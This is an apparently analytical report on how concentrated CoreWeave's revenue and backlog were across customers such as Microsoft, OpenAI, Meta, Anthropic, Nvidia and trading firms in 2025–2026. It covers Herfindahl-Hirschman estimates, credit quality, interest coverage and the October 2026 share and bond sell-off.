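CoreWeave disclosed the Nvidia order on September 15, 2025. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025), the deal traces back to April 2023 and requires Nvidia to buy capacity that CoreWeave's customers do not use. RCR Wireless' *Nvidia commits $6.3B for CoreWeave’s unused cloud capacity* describes the capacity as unsold and gives the end date as April 13, 2032.

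"Unsold" is probably the more accurate word, because take-or-pay customers already pay for chips they leave idle and Nvidia would have no reason to pay for them too. If the agreement covered $100 million of capacity a month and CoreWeave sold $80 million of it to others, Nvidia would buy the remaining $20 million. Nvidia would owe nothing if CoreWeave sold all of it.

Nvidia's $6.3 billion promise comes to just under $1 billion a year if spread evenly over its term. CoreWeave charges $20 million to $25 million per megawatt a year on its longer contracts, so that would pay for 40 to 50 megawatts. Even at half those prices, it would pay for less than 100. In November 2025, CoreWeave had more than 1,000 megawatts of contracted power still to sell, most of which it expected to bring online within two years (CoreWeave, 2025). Nvidia's promise could help if demand were temporarily weak at a few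 sites, but not if CoreWeave had a large surplus of capacity.

CoreWeave has probably needed little of Nvidia's help so far, since its near-term capacity was effectively sold out by August 2026. It also seems to have left most or all of Nvidia's order out of its backlog, which would make sense because Nvidia may owe nothing. If no customer cancelled, new commitments in the September 2025 quarter came to about $26.9 billion. Subtracting Meta's $14.2 billion and OpenAI's $6.5 billion leaves $6.2 billion, slightly less than Nvidia's order alone. Some of that probably came from Poolside, a French AI startup that Fortune also named as a driver of the quarter's increase. The calculation is rough, because CoreWeave may have recorded OpenAI's order at less than its maximum value.

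Nvidia's arrangement with Lambda looks firmer because it is for a fixed number of GPUs rather than leftover capacity. According to RCR Wireless, it covers 18,000 GPUs over five years for $1.5 billion, or about $1.90 per GPU-hour.

### Nvidia as a shareholder

In January 2026, Nvidia bought $2 billion of new CoreWeave shares at $87.20 each. By December 3, those shares were worth about $1.25 billion. Nvidia owned close to 13% of CoreWeave in August, according to Fortune. A stake that size was worth roughly $3 billion to $4 billion at the December price, depending on whether the percentage covers both classes of shares.

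That is a small investment for Nvidia, which reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion in November. CoreWeave matters more to Nvidia as a buyer of chips. CoreWeave planned to spend $37 billion to $39 billion on property and equipment in 2026, according to EconoTimes. If half of that went to Nvidia, it would be about five times the value of the stake.

Nvidia also helps neoclouds borrow. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that its investments cover part of the cost of GPUs that lenders usually won't finance in full, while its lease guarantees and promises to buy capacity make data centers easier to finance. In August 2026, Nvidia announced a plan to raise $500 billion for AI infrastructure with the investment firms Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield.

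### Why a supplier's guarantee is weaker evidence of demand

An independent customer rents chips because it expects the computing power to be worth at least the price. Nvidia can profit from guaranteeing it even if Nvidia has no use for it.

Suppose Nvidia sells CoreWeave $1 billion of equipment that cost $300 million to make, and promises to rent up to $200 million of the resulting capacity if nobody else wants it. In the worst case, Nvidia pays the $200 million and is still $500 million ahead, so its contract may only be evidence that it wanted to sell chips. A bank or a drug company that spends the same $200 million has no chip sale to offset a bad purchase, so its contract is evidence that the computing is useful to someone.

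This argument is weaker during a shortage, because Nvidia could sell the same chips to someone else without promising anything. Nvidia also gave a different reason for the CoreWeave order, telling Bloomberg that large data centers take a long time to build and that the agreement guarantees capacity will be there when needed. Nvidia may well have a use for some of that capacity. Its willingness to insure CoreWeave against unsold capacity is also mildly encouraging, since Nvidia knows a lot about demand for its chips and would not want to pay for a glut. But it could afford to be wrong, because the most it could owe is about 5% of one quarter's revenue.

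The timing of the payments is a further weakness, because Nvidia would have to buy CoreWeave's spare capacity when demand for AI computing was poor. At that point its chip sales would probably also be falling and other companies would be calling on its guarantees. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* compared Nvidia to a central bank for companies that widen the market for its chips. Dina (2026), in *Huang*, breaks down the $170 billion-plus total into up to $164.5 billion in guarantees and other commitments, as of Nvidia's July quarter, and more than $7 billion invested in AI cloud companies. The commitments include promises to pay landlords if tenants default. Nvidia could easily pay CoreWeave alone, but a downturn would hit many of these companies at once.

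### "Disciplined and selective"

On November 17, 2026, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told investors that the company would "continue to be disciplined and selective" in supporting neoclouds. In *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals*, the venture capitalist Tunguz (2026) took this as a firmer line, in which Kress was asking operators to provide their own capital and powered shells, which are finished buildings with electricity but no computers. According to the analyst Nick Patience, Nvidia's commitments apply only once a neocloud has its own financing and running capacity.

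The word "continue" suggests that Kress was at least partly describing existing practice. Kress was also running Nvidia only temporarily. Huang's resignation as chief executive had become public five days earlier (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). By December 1, Huang was back and Kress was saying Nvidia's plans were intact (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*). In October, Huang had called demand for neoclouds "off the charts". Nvidia may therefore prove more generous than Kress's remarks implied.

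Nvidia also has good reasons not to squeeze neoclouds too hard. Tunguz points out that the hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the latest quarter while developing their own chips to replace them. Other customers bought $47.5 billion, or 44% of the total. That figure includes sales to industrial companies and other businesses as well as neoclouds, so it overstates how much Nvidia depends on companies like CoreWeave. The group's share fell from 45% the quarter before, but Kress's remarks came after the latest quarter ended, so they cannot have caused the decline.

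A tougher policy would not cancel the $6.3 billion order, which CoreWeave has already signed. The policy could, however, make new support less useful, because CoreWeave needs money most while it is building, and it was counting on hardware partners for part of its 2027 funding. Smaller neoclouds would probably suffer more, because CoreWeave can still borrow against contracts with customers like Meta. Strict conditions from Nvidia might even weaken some of CoreWeave's competitors.

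### Trading firms

Financial firms are a better test of independent demand. On CoreWeave's May 2026 earnings call, management said these firms accounted for close to $10 billion of the backlog, about a tenth of the total. Trading firms use AI models to look for patterns in market data, and they can pay for computing out of trading profits, whether or not investors want to fund another AI lab. A turbulent market could even improve their ability to pay, because firms that quote prices to other traders often earn more when prices move a lot.

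Financial firms are a useful addition to CoreWeave's customer base, but their backlog depends heavily on Jane Street. If CoreWeave counted Jane Street's $6 billion order in full, less than $4 billion is left for all other financial customers. These include Hudson River Trading, whose contract value is undisclosed. In August, CoreWeave listed Hudson River Trading among the customers that had expanded their business with it.

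The table compares these commitments with those of OpenAI and Meta. It assumes that the financial firms' contracts last five years, which is the average for CoreWeave's new capacity, and that spending is spread evenly over each contract.

| Customer | Commitment ($ billion) | Average per year ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | up to 6.3, only for unsold capacity | 0 to 1.0 |
| Jane Street | 6 | 1.2 |
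| All financial firms, including Jane Street | close to 10 | 2.0 |
| OpenAI | up to 22.4 | 4.4 to 5.0 |
| Meta | about 35 | about 6 |

Together, the financial firms would bring in about a third as much as Meta. Jane Street would pay about $300 million a quarter, which was below the 10% threshold for disclosure in the September 2026 quarter.

### Poolside and other AI companies

CoreWeave's smaller AI customers add variety, but many, including Poolside, face the same risk as the large labs because they need investors' money until their sales can cover their computing bills. The value of Poolside's contract has not been published, but the $6.2 billion left over in the September 2025 quarter gives a rough ceiling. The actual value is probably lower, since that sum also includes every other order CoreWeave signed that quarter.

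AI companies and labs without an investment-grade rating made up less than $29.8 billion of CoreWeave's backlog at the end of March 2026. If OpenAI still had $18 billion to $22 billion to pay, at most $8 billion to $12 billion was left for Anthropic, Poolside, Cohere and all the others. Together, these companies had promised CoreWeave much less than Meta had.

CoreWeave's August 2026 release also listed Cognition, which makes an AI coding agent, and Databricks, which sells data software, as customers that had expanded, but gave no contract values. Databricks is hard to classify as either an AI company or another kind of business, because it sells software to thousands of companies and doesn't depend on one chatbot or model.

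### Businesses and government

The same release lists newer customers, including the construction machinery maker Caterpillar, the engineering software company Bentley Systems, the writing assistant Grammarly and Sunday Robotics. The drug discovery company Isomorphic Labs is a more surprising customer because it belongs to Alphabet, whose Google Cloud competes with CoreWeave. Either CoreWeave had something Google could not supply at the time, or Isomorphic wanted only part of CoreWeave's service, such as its software.

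A list of well-known customers can give the wrong impression of how much they spend. CoreWeave's new commitments from all customers in the June 2026 quarter came to about $7 billion, assuming nobody cancelled. A hundred businesses each paying $5 million a year would bring in $500 million, less than 4% of CoreWeave's expected 2026 revenue. They would meaningfully protect CoreWeave against the loss of a large customer only if there were many more of them, or if some began to spend on the scale of Jane Street.

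CoreWeave's government business is at an even earlier stage. Futu, an investor information service, reported in its summary of CoreWeave's September 2025 quarter that the company had launched CoreWeave Federal to serve US government agencies and that NASA was already a customer. No contract value appears to be public. US agencies can normally end a contract for the government's convenience, so a federal customer may have excellent credit but provide less certain revenue than a company bound by a take-or-pay contract.

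### Growth from existing and new customers

CoreWeave's revenue was $2.3 billion higher in the September 2026 quarter than a year earlier, and existing customers supplied about 90% of the increase, according to the company's filing as cited by Sean. New customers supplied the rest, about $230 million, or 6% of the quarter's revenue.

One existing customer was responsible for much of the growth. The filing's Customer B supplied less than 10% of revenue (under $137 million) in the September 2025 quarter and 30% (about $1.1 billion) a year later. If "Customer B" is the same company in both columns, as it probably is, its spending rose by at least $960 million. That increase is more than four times the amount from all new customers, so Customer B cannot have been one of them.

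A company can become less dependent on its largest customer by selling more to its smaller existing ones. In November 2025, CoreWeave described its latest Meta and OpenAI contracts as both expansions of existing relationships and a move away from reliance on any single customer, and both can be true. But this kind of diversification leaves the company relying on several very large customers rather than a broad base of smaller ones.

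The low share from new customers is only weak evidence that CoreWeave struggles to attract them. The figure mostly reflects deals signed well before the summer of 2026. During the shortage, CoreWeave could also fill its data centers by selling more to existing customers, so it had little reason to spend money looking for new ones.

Interviews with buyers suggest that CoreWeave would find it harder to win new business without the GPU shortage. *CoreWeave's next test* (Vellante, 2026) drew on 13 interviews with customers and potential customers, nine of them at large organizations. Customers turned to CoreWeave because GPUs were scarce, and its performance, cost and user experience gave them reasons to stay. Some successful trials did not lead to a contract, and the software these organizations already ran was still closely tied to the hyperscalers. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how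 often CoreWeave loses such sales, but the obstacle is plausible because a company that keeps its data and applications on Amazon's cloud has to move or connect them before it can make much use of CoreWeave.

Anthropic could soon change the split between new and existing customers. At the upper estimate of $650 million a quarter, it would provide nearly three times as much revenue as all new customers did in the September quarter. Jane Street already had capacity with CoreWeave, so most of the revenue from its $6 billion order will probably count as growth from an existing customer.

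## How far CoreWeave's dependence has changed

CoreWeave's largest customer supplied 67% of its revenue in July to September 2025. A year later, its largest customer supplied 30%. The customer that had supplied 67% barely cut its spending, but its share shrank because sales to everyone else grew so fast. The change in CoreWeave's backlog was less favorable, because Meta's April 2026 order increased one customer's share of it just as the Anthropic contract was reducing that share.

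### Revenue by customer

The table lists the customers that reached the 10% disclosure threshold, with their spending calculated from the percentages. The figures for March come from CoreWeave's quarterly filing, and those for June and September 2026 from later filings that Sean reprints. A dash means the customer's share for that quarter is unknown.

| Quarter ending | Customer A | Customer B | Customer C |
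|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 72% ($707 million) | under 10% | under 10% |
| June 2025 (estimate) | about 72% ($869 million) | – | – |
| September 2025 | 67% ($915 million) | under 10% | under 10% |
| December 2025 (estimate) | about 60% ($926 million) | – | – |
| March 2026 | 45% ($935 million) | 20% ($416 million) | under 10% |
| June 2026 | 36% ($927 million) | 26% ($670 million) | 10% ($258 million) |
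| September 2026 | 24% ($879 million) | 30% ($1,098 million) | under 10% |

The two estimates come from subtracting known quarters from longer periods. Customer A supplied 70% of revenue in the first nine months of 2025, or $2,491 million. Subtracting its spending in the March and September quarters leaves $869 million for the June quarter, when CoreWeave's revenue was $1,212 million. For the full year, the analysis site Bakshi Finance puts the customer's share at 67%. CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to regulators, gives revenue of $5.1 billion, so Customer A spent about $3,417 million over the year and $926 million in the December quarter. Because the published percentages are rounded, each estimated share could be off by up to 3 points.

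The same kind of arithmetic indicates that CoreWeave kept the same lettering through the first nine months of 2026. Sean suggests that it may have changed the letters between June and September, when Customer B overtook Customer A. But Customer A's spending in the three quarters adds up to $2,741 million, or 33% of nine-month revenue, which matches the share CoreWeave reported for Customer A. If the company had swapped the two letters in September, the figure would have been 24%. Customer B's quarters also add up to its reported 26%.

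Customer A is also very probably the same company in 2025 and 2026. Its spending stayed between $869 million and $935 million for six quarters in a row, which would be unlikely if the label had moved to a different buyer. Bakshi Finance identifies it as Microsoft, and that fits CoreWeave's prospectus, which named Microsoft as the source of 62% of revenue in 2024.

Customer B is probably OpenAI. Its $1,098 million in the September 2026 quarter is close to the minimum of $1.1 billion a quarter that OpenAI would pay if its three announced orders were running at full value. Meta's September 2025 order averages about $0.6 billion a quarter, and its larger order does not start until 2027. This identification is less certain than Microsoft's, because Meta could be Customer B if its older, unpublished orders are big or if it pays more in the early years.

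### The Herfindahl-Hirschman index

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration across all customers, not just the largest. It is the sum of the squares of each customer's share of revenue, so it equals 1 for a company with one customer and 0.1 for a company with ten equal customers. Dividing 1 by the HHI gives the effective number of customers, which is the number of equal-sized customers that would produce the same index.

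CoreWeave's HHI can only be worked out as a range, because the company does not publish shares below 10%. For the September 2025 quarter, the calculation goes as follows:

- Customer A adds 0.67² = 0.449.
- The other 33% adds almost nothing if it comes from a great many small customers.
- It adds the most if it comes from as few customers as the 10% rule allows. That means three at just under 10% and one at 3%, which add 3 × 0.10² + 0.03² = 0.031.
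- The HHI is therefore between 0.449 and 0.480, equal to about two customers of the same size.

For September 2026:

- Customers A and B add 0.24² + 0.30² = 0.148.
- The other 46% adds between almost nothing and 4 × 0.10² + 0.06² = 0.044.
- The HHI is between 0.148 and 0.191, equal to between five and seven customers of the same size.

| Period | HHI | Effective number of customers |
|---|---|---|
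| Full year 2023 | 0.20–0.22 | 4.5–5.1 |
| Full year 2024 | 0.41–0.43 | 2.3–2.5 |
| March 2025 quarter | 0.52–0.54 | 1.8–1.9 |
| June 2025 quarter (estimate) | 0.52–0.54 | 1.8–1.9 |
| September 2025 quarter | 0.45–0.48 | 2.1–2.2 |
| December 2025 quarter (estimate) | 0.36–0.42 | 2.4–2.8 |
| March 2026 quarter | 0.24–0.28 | 3.6–4.1 |
| June 2026 quarter | 0.21–0.23 | 4.3–4.8 |
| September 2026 quarter | 0.15–0.19 | 5.2–6.8 |

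The June 2025 estimate assumes that no second customer reached 10%. The December 2025 estimate allows for a second customer with up to 20%, which was Customer B's share in the following quarter.

The ranges for September 2025 and September 2026 are far apart, so concentration fell whatever the undisclosed customer shares were. The fall began before the Anthropic deal. The effective number of customers had roughly doubled by the March 2026 quarter, which ended before CoreWeave announced the agreement.

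The improvement looks less remarkable when compared with 2023. According to Bakshi Finance, three customers supplied 35%, 21% and 17% of revenue that year, or an effective number of about five customers. CoreWeave then became much more dependent on Microsoft in 2024 and early 2025, and by September 2026 it was only a little more diversified than in 2023. It was also much larger by then. In the September 2026 quarter, it took about six days to earn $229 million, its revenue for all of 2023.

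The index also treats Microsoft and OpenAI as unrelated, although Microsoft rented at least some of its CoreWeave capacity to run OpenAI's models. If Customers A and B are those two companies, counting them as one lowers the effective number of customers in September 2026 to between 3.0 and 3.4. The same method gives between 1.6 and 2.2 a year earlier, so concentration fell even under this harshest calculation.

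### What drove the fall

Customer A's share of revenue fell by 43 percentage points in a year, nearly all because revenue from other customers grew. Its own quarterly spending fell by only about $36 million.

| | Change in quarterly revenue, September 2025 to September 2026 ($ million) | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Customer A | about −36 | −2% |
| Customer B | +960 to +1,100 | 42% to 48% |
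| Everyone else | +1,230 to +1,370 | 54% to 60% |
| Total | +2,296 | 100% |

The ranges reflect the fact that Customer B could have spent anything from nothing to $137 million in the September 2025 quarter.

The smaller customers did more to reduce concentration than Customer B, although Customer B is the most visible part of this growth. If Customer B had grown as it did but the smaller customers had not, the HHI would have fallen only to between 0.34 and 0.38, because CoreWeave would have had two dominant customers instead of one. If only the smaller customers had grown, the HHI would have fallen to 0.21 or less.

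Each of these customers supplied less than a tenth of CoreWeave's revenue, but could still have spent up to $366 million in the September 2026 quarter. There must have been at least five of them, because together they made up 46% of revenue. Meta was probably one. They also accounted for more than half of the growth, which suggests that CoreWeave's business broadened more than the low share of growth from new customers implies, although most of them had bought from CoreWeave before.

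Anthropic can have contributed little to the fall in concentration. CoreWeave expected Anthropic's first capacity to come online only later in 2026, and all new customers together added about $230 million to the September quarter. Even if Anthropic had accounted for all $230 million, the lower end of the HHI range without it would have been about 0.17 instead of 0.15, compared with 0.45 a year earlier. The fall came mostly from contracts that CoreWeave signed in 2025 or before. This conclusion would be wrong only if CoreWeave counted Anthropic as an existing customer and Anthropic spent heavily before its capacity was due.

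The Anthropic contract should have more effect in 2027. At $650 million a quarter, the top of the estimated range, it would raise the effective number of customers by about one from its September 2026 level. At $100 million a quarter, the bottom of the range, it would barely change the number.

Meta will account for a larger share of CoreWeave's revenue. With both announced orders running in full, it would pay about $1.5 billion a quarter. If every other customer kept spending at the September 2026 rate, Meta and Customers A and B would together supply 67% to 73% of revenue. The HHI would be 0.16 to 0.20, about the same as it is now, because Meta's growth would shrink the shares of the other two. CoreWeave would need its remaining customers to keep growing for its revenue to become less concentrated than it is today.

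### The largest customer's share of backlog

In November 2025, Nitin Agrawal said the largest customer's share of backlog had fallen from about 85% at the start of the year to about 50% at midyear and about 35% at the end of September. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* also gives a 35% limit for the end of December. The company does not appear to have published a figure for 2026, so the later rows of the table use Meta's announced orders, which total $35.2 billion.

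| Date | Backlog ($ billion) | Largest customer's share | Amount ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 15.1 | about 85%, probably Microsoft | 12.8 |
| June 2025 | about 30 | about 50%, probably OpenAI | 15 |
| September 2025 | 55.6 | about 35% | 19.5 |
| December 2025 | 66.8 | up to 35% | up to 23.4 |
| March 2026 | 99.4 | about 35%, Meta (estimate) | 35.2 |
| June 2026 | 104.2 | about 34%, Meta (estimate) | 35.2 |
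| September 2026 | about 132.5 | at least 27%, Meta (estimate) | 35.2 or more |

The $15.1 billion for the start of 2025 is remaining performance obligations, not backlog.

The largest customer's share of CoreWeave's backlog fell by more than half during 2025, to about 35% in September. It was still about 35% in March 2026, even though the backlog had grown by nearly 80%, because Meta's orders grew even faster. The amount CoreWeave is counting on from a single customer has risen from about $13 billion at the start of 2025 to at least $35 billion now.

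The estimate of Meta's share for September 2026 depends on how much Meta signed of the commitments, worth more than $25 billion, that CoreWeave added early in that quarter. Meta's share was about 27% if it signed none of them and about 45% if it signed them all. In August, CoreWeave described these commitments as part of demand from "a broadening set of customers" (CoreWeave), which makes the highest figure unlikely. But management could have used the same words if one existing customer had signed half of the new commitments.

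Microsoft now makes up a much larger share of CoreWeave's revenue than of its backlog. If Microsoft's $12.8 billion of commitments at the start of 2025 has shrunk by everything Customer A has paid since, $6.7 billion was left at the end of September 2026, or 5% of the total backlog. At Customer A's current rate of spending, that would run out around the middle of 2028. Microsoft's sixth contract, whose size is unknown, makes that date later, and any renewals would too. Without renewals, CoreWeave's dependence on Microsoft will end when the contracts run out.

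### Anthropic's effect on the backlog

Meta's $21 billion order raised Meta's share of CoreWeave's backlog, while the Anthropic contract lowered it. The backlog was $66.8 billion at the end of 2025, and Meta's September order of $14.2 billion was 21% of that. Adding only the $21 billion order raises Meta's total to $35.2 billion and the backlog to $87.8 billion, so Meta's share becomes 40%. The table then adds an Anthropic contract of various sizes, covering the estimated range of $2 billion to $13 billion, and leaves everything else unchanged.

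| Anthropic contract ($ billion) | Backlog ($ billion) | Meta's share | OpenAI's share | Anthropic's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.8 | 40.1% | 25.5% | – |
| 2 | 89.8 | 39.2% | 24.9% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 92.8 | 37.9% | 24.1% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 97.8 | 36.0% | 22.9% | 10.2% |
| 13 | 100.8 | 34.9% | 22.2% | 12.9% |

Anthropic's contract therefore lowered Meta's share of the backlog by between 1 and 5 percentage points, after Meta's own order had raised it by 19. The actual March backlog of $99.4 billion, which also includes Jane Street and other new orders, gives nearly the same result. Meta accounted for 35.4% of that total, and would have accounted for between 36.1% and 40.7% without Anthropic.

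The announcements of April 9 and 10 together probably left CoreWeave's backlog more concentrated. OpenAI's three orders made up 34% of the backlog at the end of 2025, so it was probably the largest customer. After both announcements, the largest was Meta, with 35% to 39%. An HHI that counts only the announced orders of Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic rises from 0.16 to 0.23 with Meta's April 9 order, then falls to between 0.19 and 0.22 with Anthropic's. Investors who bought the shares on April 10 because CoreWeave was diversifying were right that the Anthropic order reduced concentration, but it reversed only part of the previous day's increase.

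These shares are rough, and the errors do not all point the same way:

- *Capacity already delivered.* For Meta this matters little so far. If Meta is neither Customer A nor Customer B, it paid less than $831 million in the first nine months of 2026, so nearly all of the $35.2 billion is still to come. OpenAI's share needs a bigger correction. If it is Customer B, it has paid at least $2.2 billion.
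- *Unannounced orders.* Meta had contracts with CoreWeave before September 2025, and their remaining value would raise its share.
- *Maximum values.* CoreWeave may have counted less than the full $14.2 billion in the backlog, which would lower Meta's share.

None of these would change the comparison between the two deals. Even at $13 billion, the Anthropic contract is $8 billion smaller than Meta's order. It would have had to be about $80 billion to bring Meta's share back down to 21%.

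### Credit quality

Losing a customer matters most if the customer stops paying, so a creditworthy customer with a large share can be less risky than a financially weak one with a smaller share. The table shows each customer's creditworthiness and share.

| Customer | Investment grade? | Share of revenue, September 2026 quarter | Estimated share of backlog, end of September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
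| Microsoft (probably Customer A) | yes | 24% | 5%, plus its sixth contract |
| OpenAI (probably Customer B) | no | 30% | about 15% |
| Meta | yes | under 10% | 26% to 27%, or more |
| Anthropic | probably not | at most 6% | 2% to 10% |
| Financial firms | varies | not disclosed | up to 8% |

In the September 2025 quarter, at least 67% of CoreWeave's revenue came from an investment-grade customer. A year later, Microsoft and Meta together supplied less than 34%. Other investment-grade companies must have supplied some of the rest, but probably not enough to bring the total back to 67%. So CoreWeave's revenue became less concentrated, but each dollar of it became riskier.

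The mix of customers in the backlog changed differently. At the start of 2025, Microsoft, an investment-grade customer, accounted for at least 85% of the backlog. By the middle of the year, OpenAI probably accounted for about half, which would leave at most 50% for investment-grade customers. Meta's first large order then raised the investment-grade share, which Agrawal said in November 2025 was more than 60%.

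In May 2026, he said that AI labs and other AI companies without an investment-grade rating made up less than 30% of the backlog. The change from November's figure of under 40% does not necessarily show an improvement, because the May figure leaves out customers without such a rating that are not AI companies, which could include trading firms. Financial customers held close to 10% of the backlog at the time. If none of them was investment grade, the investment-grade share was still only known to be above 60%, the same as in November.

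Anthropic's contract makes the backlog more diverse but, if Anthropic belongs to the unrated group, slightly weaker. That group accounted for at most $29.8 billion of the $99.4 billion backlog, or 30%. If Anthropic's contract is worth $10 billion, the maximum without it would be $19.8 billion of $89.4 billion, or 22%. If the contract is worth $5 billion, the maximum without it would be 26%. A lender would probably have preferred another $10 billion from Meta, even though that would have raised Meta's share.

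Customers' unpaid bills are another measure of what CoreWeave could lose if one of them defaulted. At the end of December 2025, Customer A owed 68% of the total, or about $2.2 billion, which was more than it had spent with CoreWeave in two quarters. By the end of March 2026, its share had fallen to 39%, or about $0.8 billion, while Customer B owed 17% and Customer C 22%. Customer C owed about $466 million, although it had supplied less than $208 million of revenue that quarter. CoreWeave had probably billed it for service not yet provided. If so, the loss from a default would have been more in future sales than in payment for past work.

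### Management's case and the critics' replies

CoreWeave's executives have presented diversification as a success since late 2025. Agrawal said in November that the company had reduced customer concentration "significantly", and Michael Intrator added that the number of customers spending more than $100 million over twelve months had tripled in a year. According to the annual report, the number of cloud customers grew by about 150% in 2025.

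The customer count is the weakest of these claims. It grew by 150% in the same year that the largest customer's share of revenue rose from 62% to 67%. The number of $100 million customers is more useful because each supplied at least 2% of 2025 revenue, but CoreWeave did not say how many there were. A rise from two to six would be a much smaller change than one from ten to thirty.

Agrawal's backlog figures have held up better. When he gave them, Customer A still supplied 67% of revenue, and the figures counted signed contracts rather than sales, so doubting them was reasonable. A year later the contracts had turned into sales, and the largest customer's share of revenue had fallen to 30%.

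Management's explanation of CoreWeave's growth is also mostly accurate. In the *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), executives credited the "hyper-growth" of existing customers and demand from new kinds of business. Existing customers supplied about 90% of the growth in the September quarter. Apart from the trading firms, the new kinds of business are harder to see in the figures.

When CoreWeave filed to go public, Garfinkle (2025) listed its reliance on two customers for 77% of revenue among the warning signs in the prospectus. The comparable figure in September 2026 was 54%, and by then critics were more concerned about future payments. Sirois (2026), in *Counterparty Concentration and Depreciation Define CoreWeave Now*, argued that if either Meta or OpenAI pulled back on its orders, it would strain both CoreWeave's backlog and its debt payments.

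One test of that argument is whether CoreWeave could still pay its interest if its largest customer stopped paying. The calculation uses adjusted EBITDA, CoreWeave's measure of earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs. For September 2026, it assumes the 59% margin that Sirois reports for the June quarter. It also assumes the worst case, in which CoreWeave could neither rent out the idle chips nor cut any costs.

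| $ million | September 2025 quarter | September 2026 quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted EBITDA | 838 | about 2,160 |
| Revenue from the largest customer | 915 | 1,098 |
| Earnings left without it | −77 | about 1,060 |
| Interest expense | 311 | 846 |

In 2025, losing Microsoft would have left CoreWeave unable to pay any of its interest from earnings. In 2026, it could lose its largest customer and still cover its interest, though with only about $200 million a quarter to spare. If Customers A and B both stopped paying, earnings would fall to less than $200 million, far below the interest bill.

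So Sirois is right that concentration still matters, and CoreWeave's heavier debt has offset much of the safety that a broader customer base would otherwise have given it. Besides interest, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion of debt due within a year at the end of March 2026, an average of $1.9 billion a quarter. It could not have repaid that from earnings even if every customer had paid on time, and new loans would have been much harder to get after losing a buyer of that size.

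The test is severe, because the contracts oblige customers to pay and CoreWeave could have rented the chips to others during the 2026 shortage. It is too lenient in one way, because it removes only one customer and assumes all the others carry on as before.

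## The October 2026 sell-off as a test of the wider customer base

In October 2026, investors sold CoreWeave's shares and bonds heavily, although journalists did not attribute the sell-off to the loss of any customer. The shares fell more than 40% in the month to November 10 (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*). That day, the company reported a record backlog of $132.5 billion. Its customer base was much broader than a year earlier, when one buyer supplied two thirds of its revenue.

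### How the sell-off unfolded

The heaviest selling of mid-October came on Wednesday, October 14. CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5%, their largest drop since February, and its bonds fell for a second day (Phillips and Peck, 2026, *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*). Yields on the bonds, which rise when prices fall, went above 15%. By the next morning, the yield on CoreWeave's 2031 notes, which it had sold in April at 9.75%, had passed 16%. The shares were down another 6% before the market opened (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount*).

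Investors who sold in October did not yet have the September backlog figure, but they could make a good estimate of it. CoreWeave had reported a backlog of $104.2 billion for the end of June and had said in August that it had since added more than $25 billion. Subtracting a quarter's revenue gives about $125 billion.

The price of insurance against a CoreWeave default also rose sharply. With a credit default swap, the buyer pays a yearly fee and the seller covers the loss if the company defaults. In mid-October, the fee was about 10% of the insured amount. A common approximation turns the fee into a probability:

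chance of default within five years = 1 − e^(−5 × yearly fee ÷ share of the money lost in a default)

If creditors would lose half their money in a default, a 10% fee implies a 63% chance of default, which matches the figure BNN Bloomberg gave. A year earlier, the implied chance was about 30%. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the fee reached a record 13.14% in late November, which implies a 73% chance on the same assumption. The true risk was probably lower, because sellers of this insurance also charge extra for bearing the risk. Still, investors came to see a default as more than twice as likely even as CoreWeave's customer base broadened.

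### The causes reported

Phillips and Peck found the immediate cause of the October 14 fall hard to identify. US inflation for September was higher than expected, and the yield on ten-year government bonds briefly passed 5.30% that morning. Higher yields would hurt a company that borrows as much as CoreWeave. But yields fell back by the end of the day as investors looked for safety, so interest rates cannot be the whole explanation.

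Investors were also becoming less willing to fund data centers. Several companies had postponed share listings, including Firmus, an Australian data center operator backed by Nvidia. John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors disliked speculative debt that companies would have to refinance at very high rates. BNN Bloomberg described wider doubts about whether the industry could sustain a construction boom so dependent on borrowing.

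Michael Intrator told staff in a memo that there would be times when "the market misunderstands and acts irrationally". He had some grounds, since CoreWeave's next results beat analysts' revenue forecasts. However, investors were less worried about the company's sales than about whether it could keep borrowing at a cost its contracts could support.

### Comparison with other AI shares

CoreWeave fell much further than the rest of the industry. By the close on October 14, the SOX, an index of chip companies, had lost 7.5% for the month, about half of what CoreWeave lost that day alone. Other neoclouds and Oracle also fell that day, and SiliconANGLE, the outlet Wheatley writes for, linked their losses to concern about CoreWeave's debt.

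A similar pattern appeared on December 4, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Falls 12.23% as AI-Linked Shares Retreat Alongside Major Indexes* (2026). The Nasdaq Composite lost 2.37%, Oracle 9.44% and the chip designer Arm 10.15%. If CoreWeave's beta is 2, the market's fall explains 4.7 points of its 12.23% loss, leaving an abnormal return of about −7.5%. Arm does not rent out data centers, so most of the remaining loss probably reflects a general retreat from AI shares rather than news about CoreWeave.

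Debt is one reason CoreWeave's shares swing so much. 24/7 Wall St.'s *CoreWeave CEO reveals $9 billion in customer prepayments funding GPU buildout* (2026) put the market value of the shares at $22.4 billion on November 10, while the company owed about $46.9 billion. If lenders expect full repayment, the whole business was worth about $69.3 billion. A 10% fall in that value would reduce the value of the shares by $6.9 billion, or 31%. So part of the 40% loss could come from a fairly modest change in what investors thought the business was worth.

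### When customers share the same risk

Having more customers protects a supplier best when the customers' troubles are unrelated. CoreWeave's largest customers all depend to some extent on demand for AI. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little else, and Meta and Microsoft are spending heavily because they expect that demand to grow. They also depend on one another. Microsoft has financed OpenAI and rents computing power to Anthropic, and Nvidia supplies nearly all of them and invests in CoreWeave. According to BNN Bloomberg, critics say that neoclouds are vulnerable to any cooling in AI demand.

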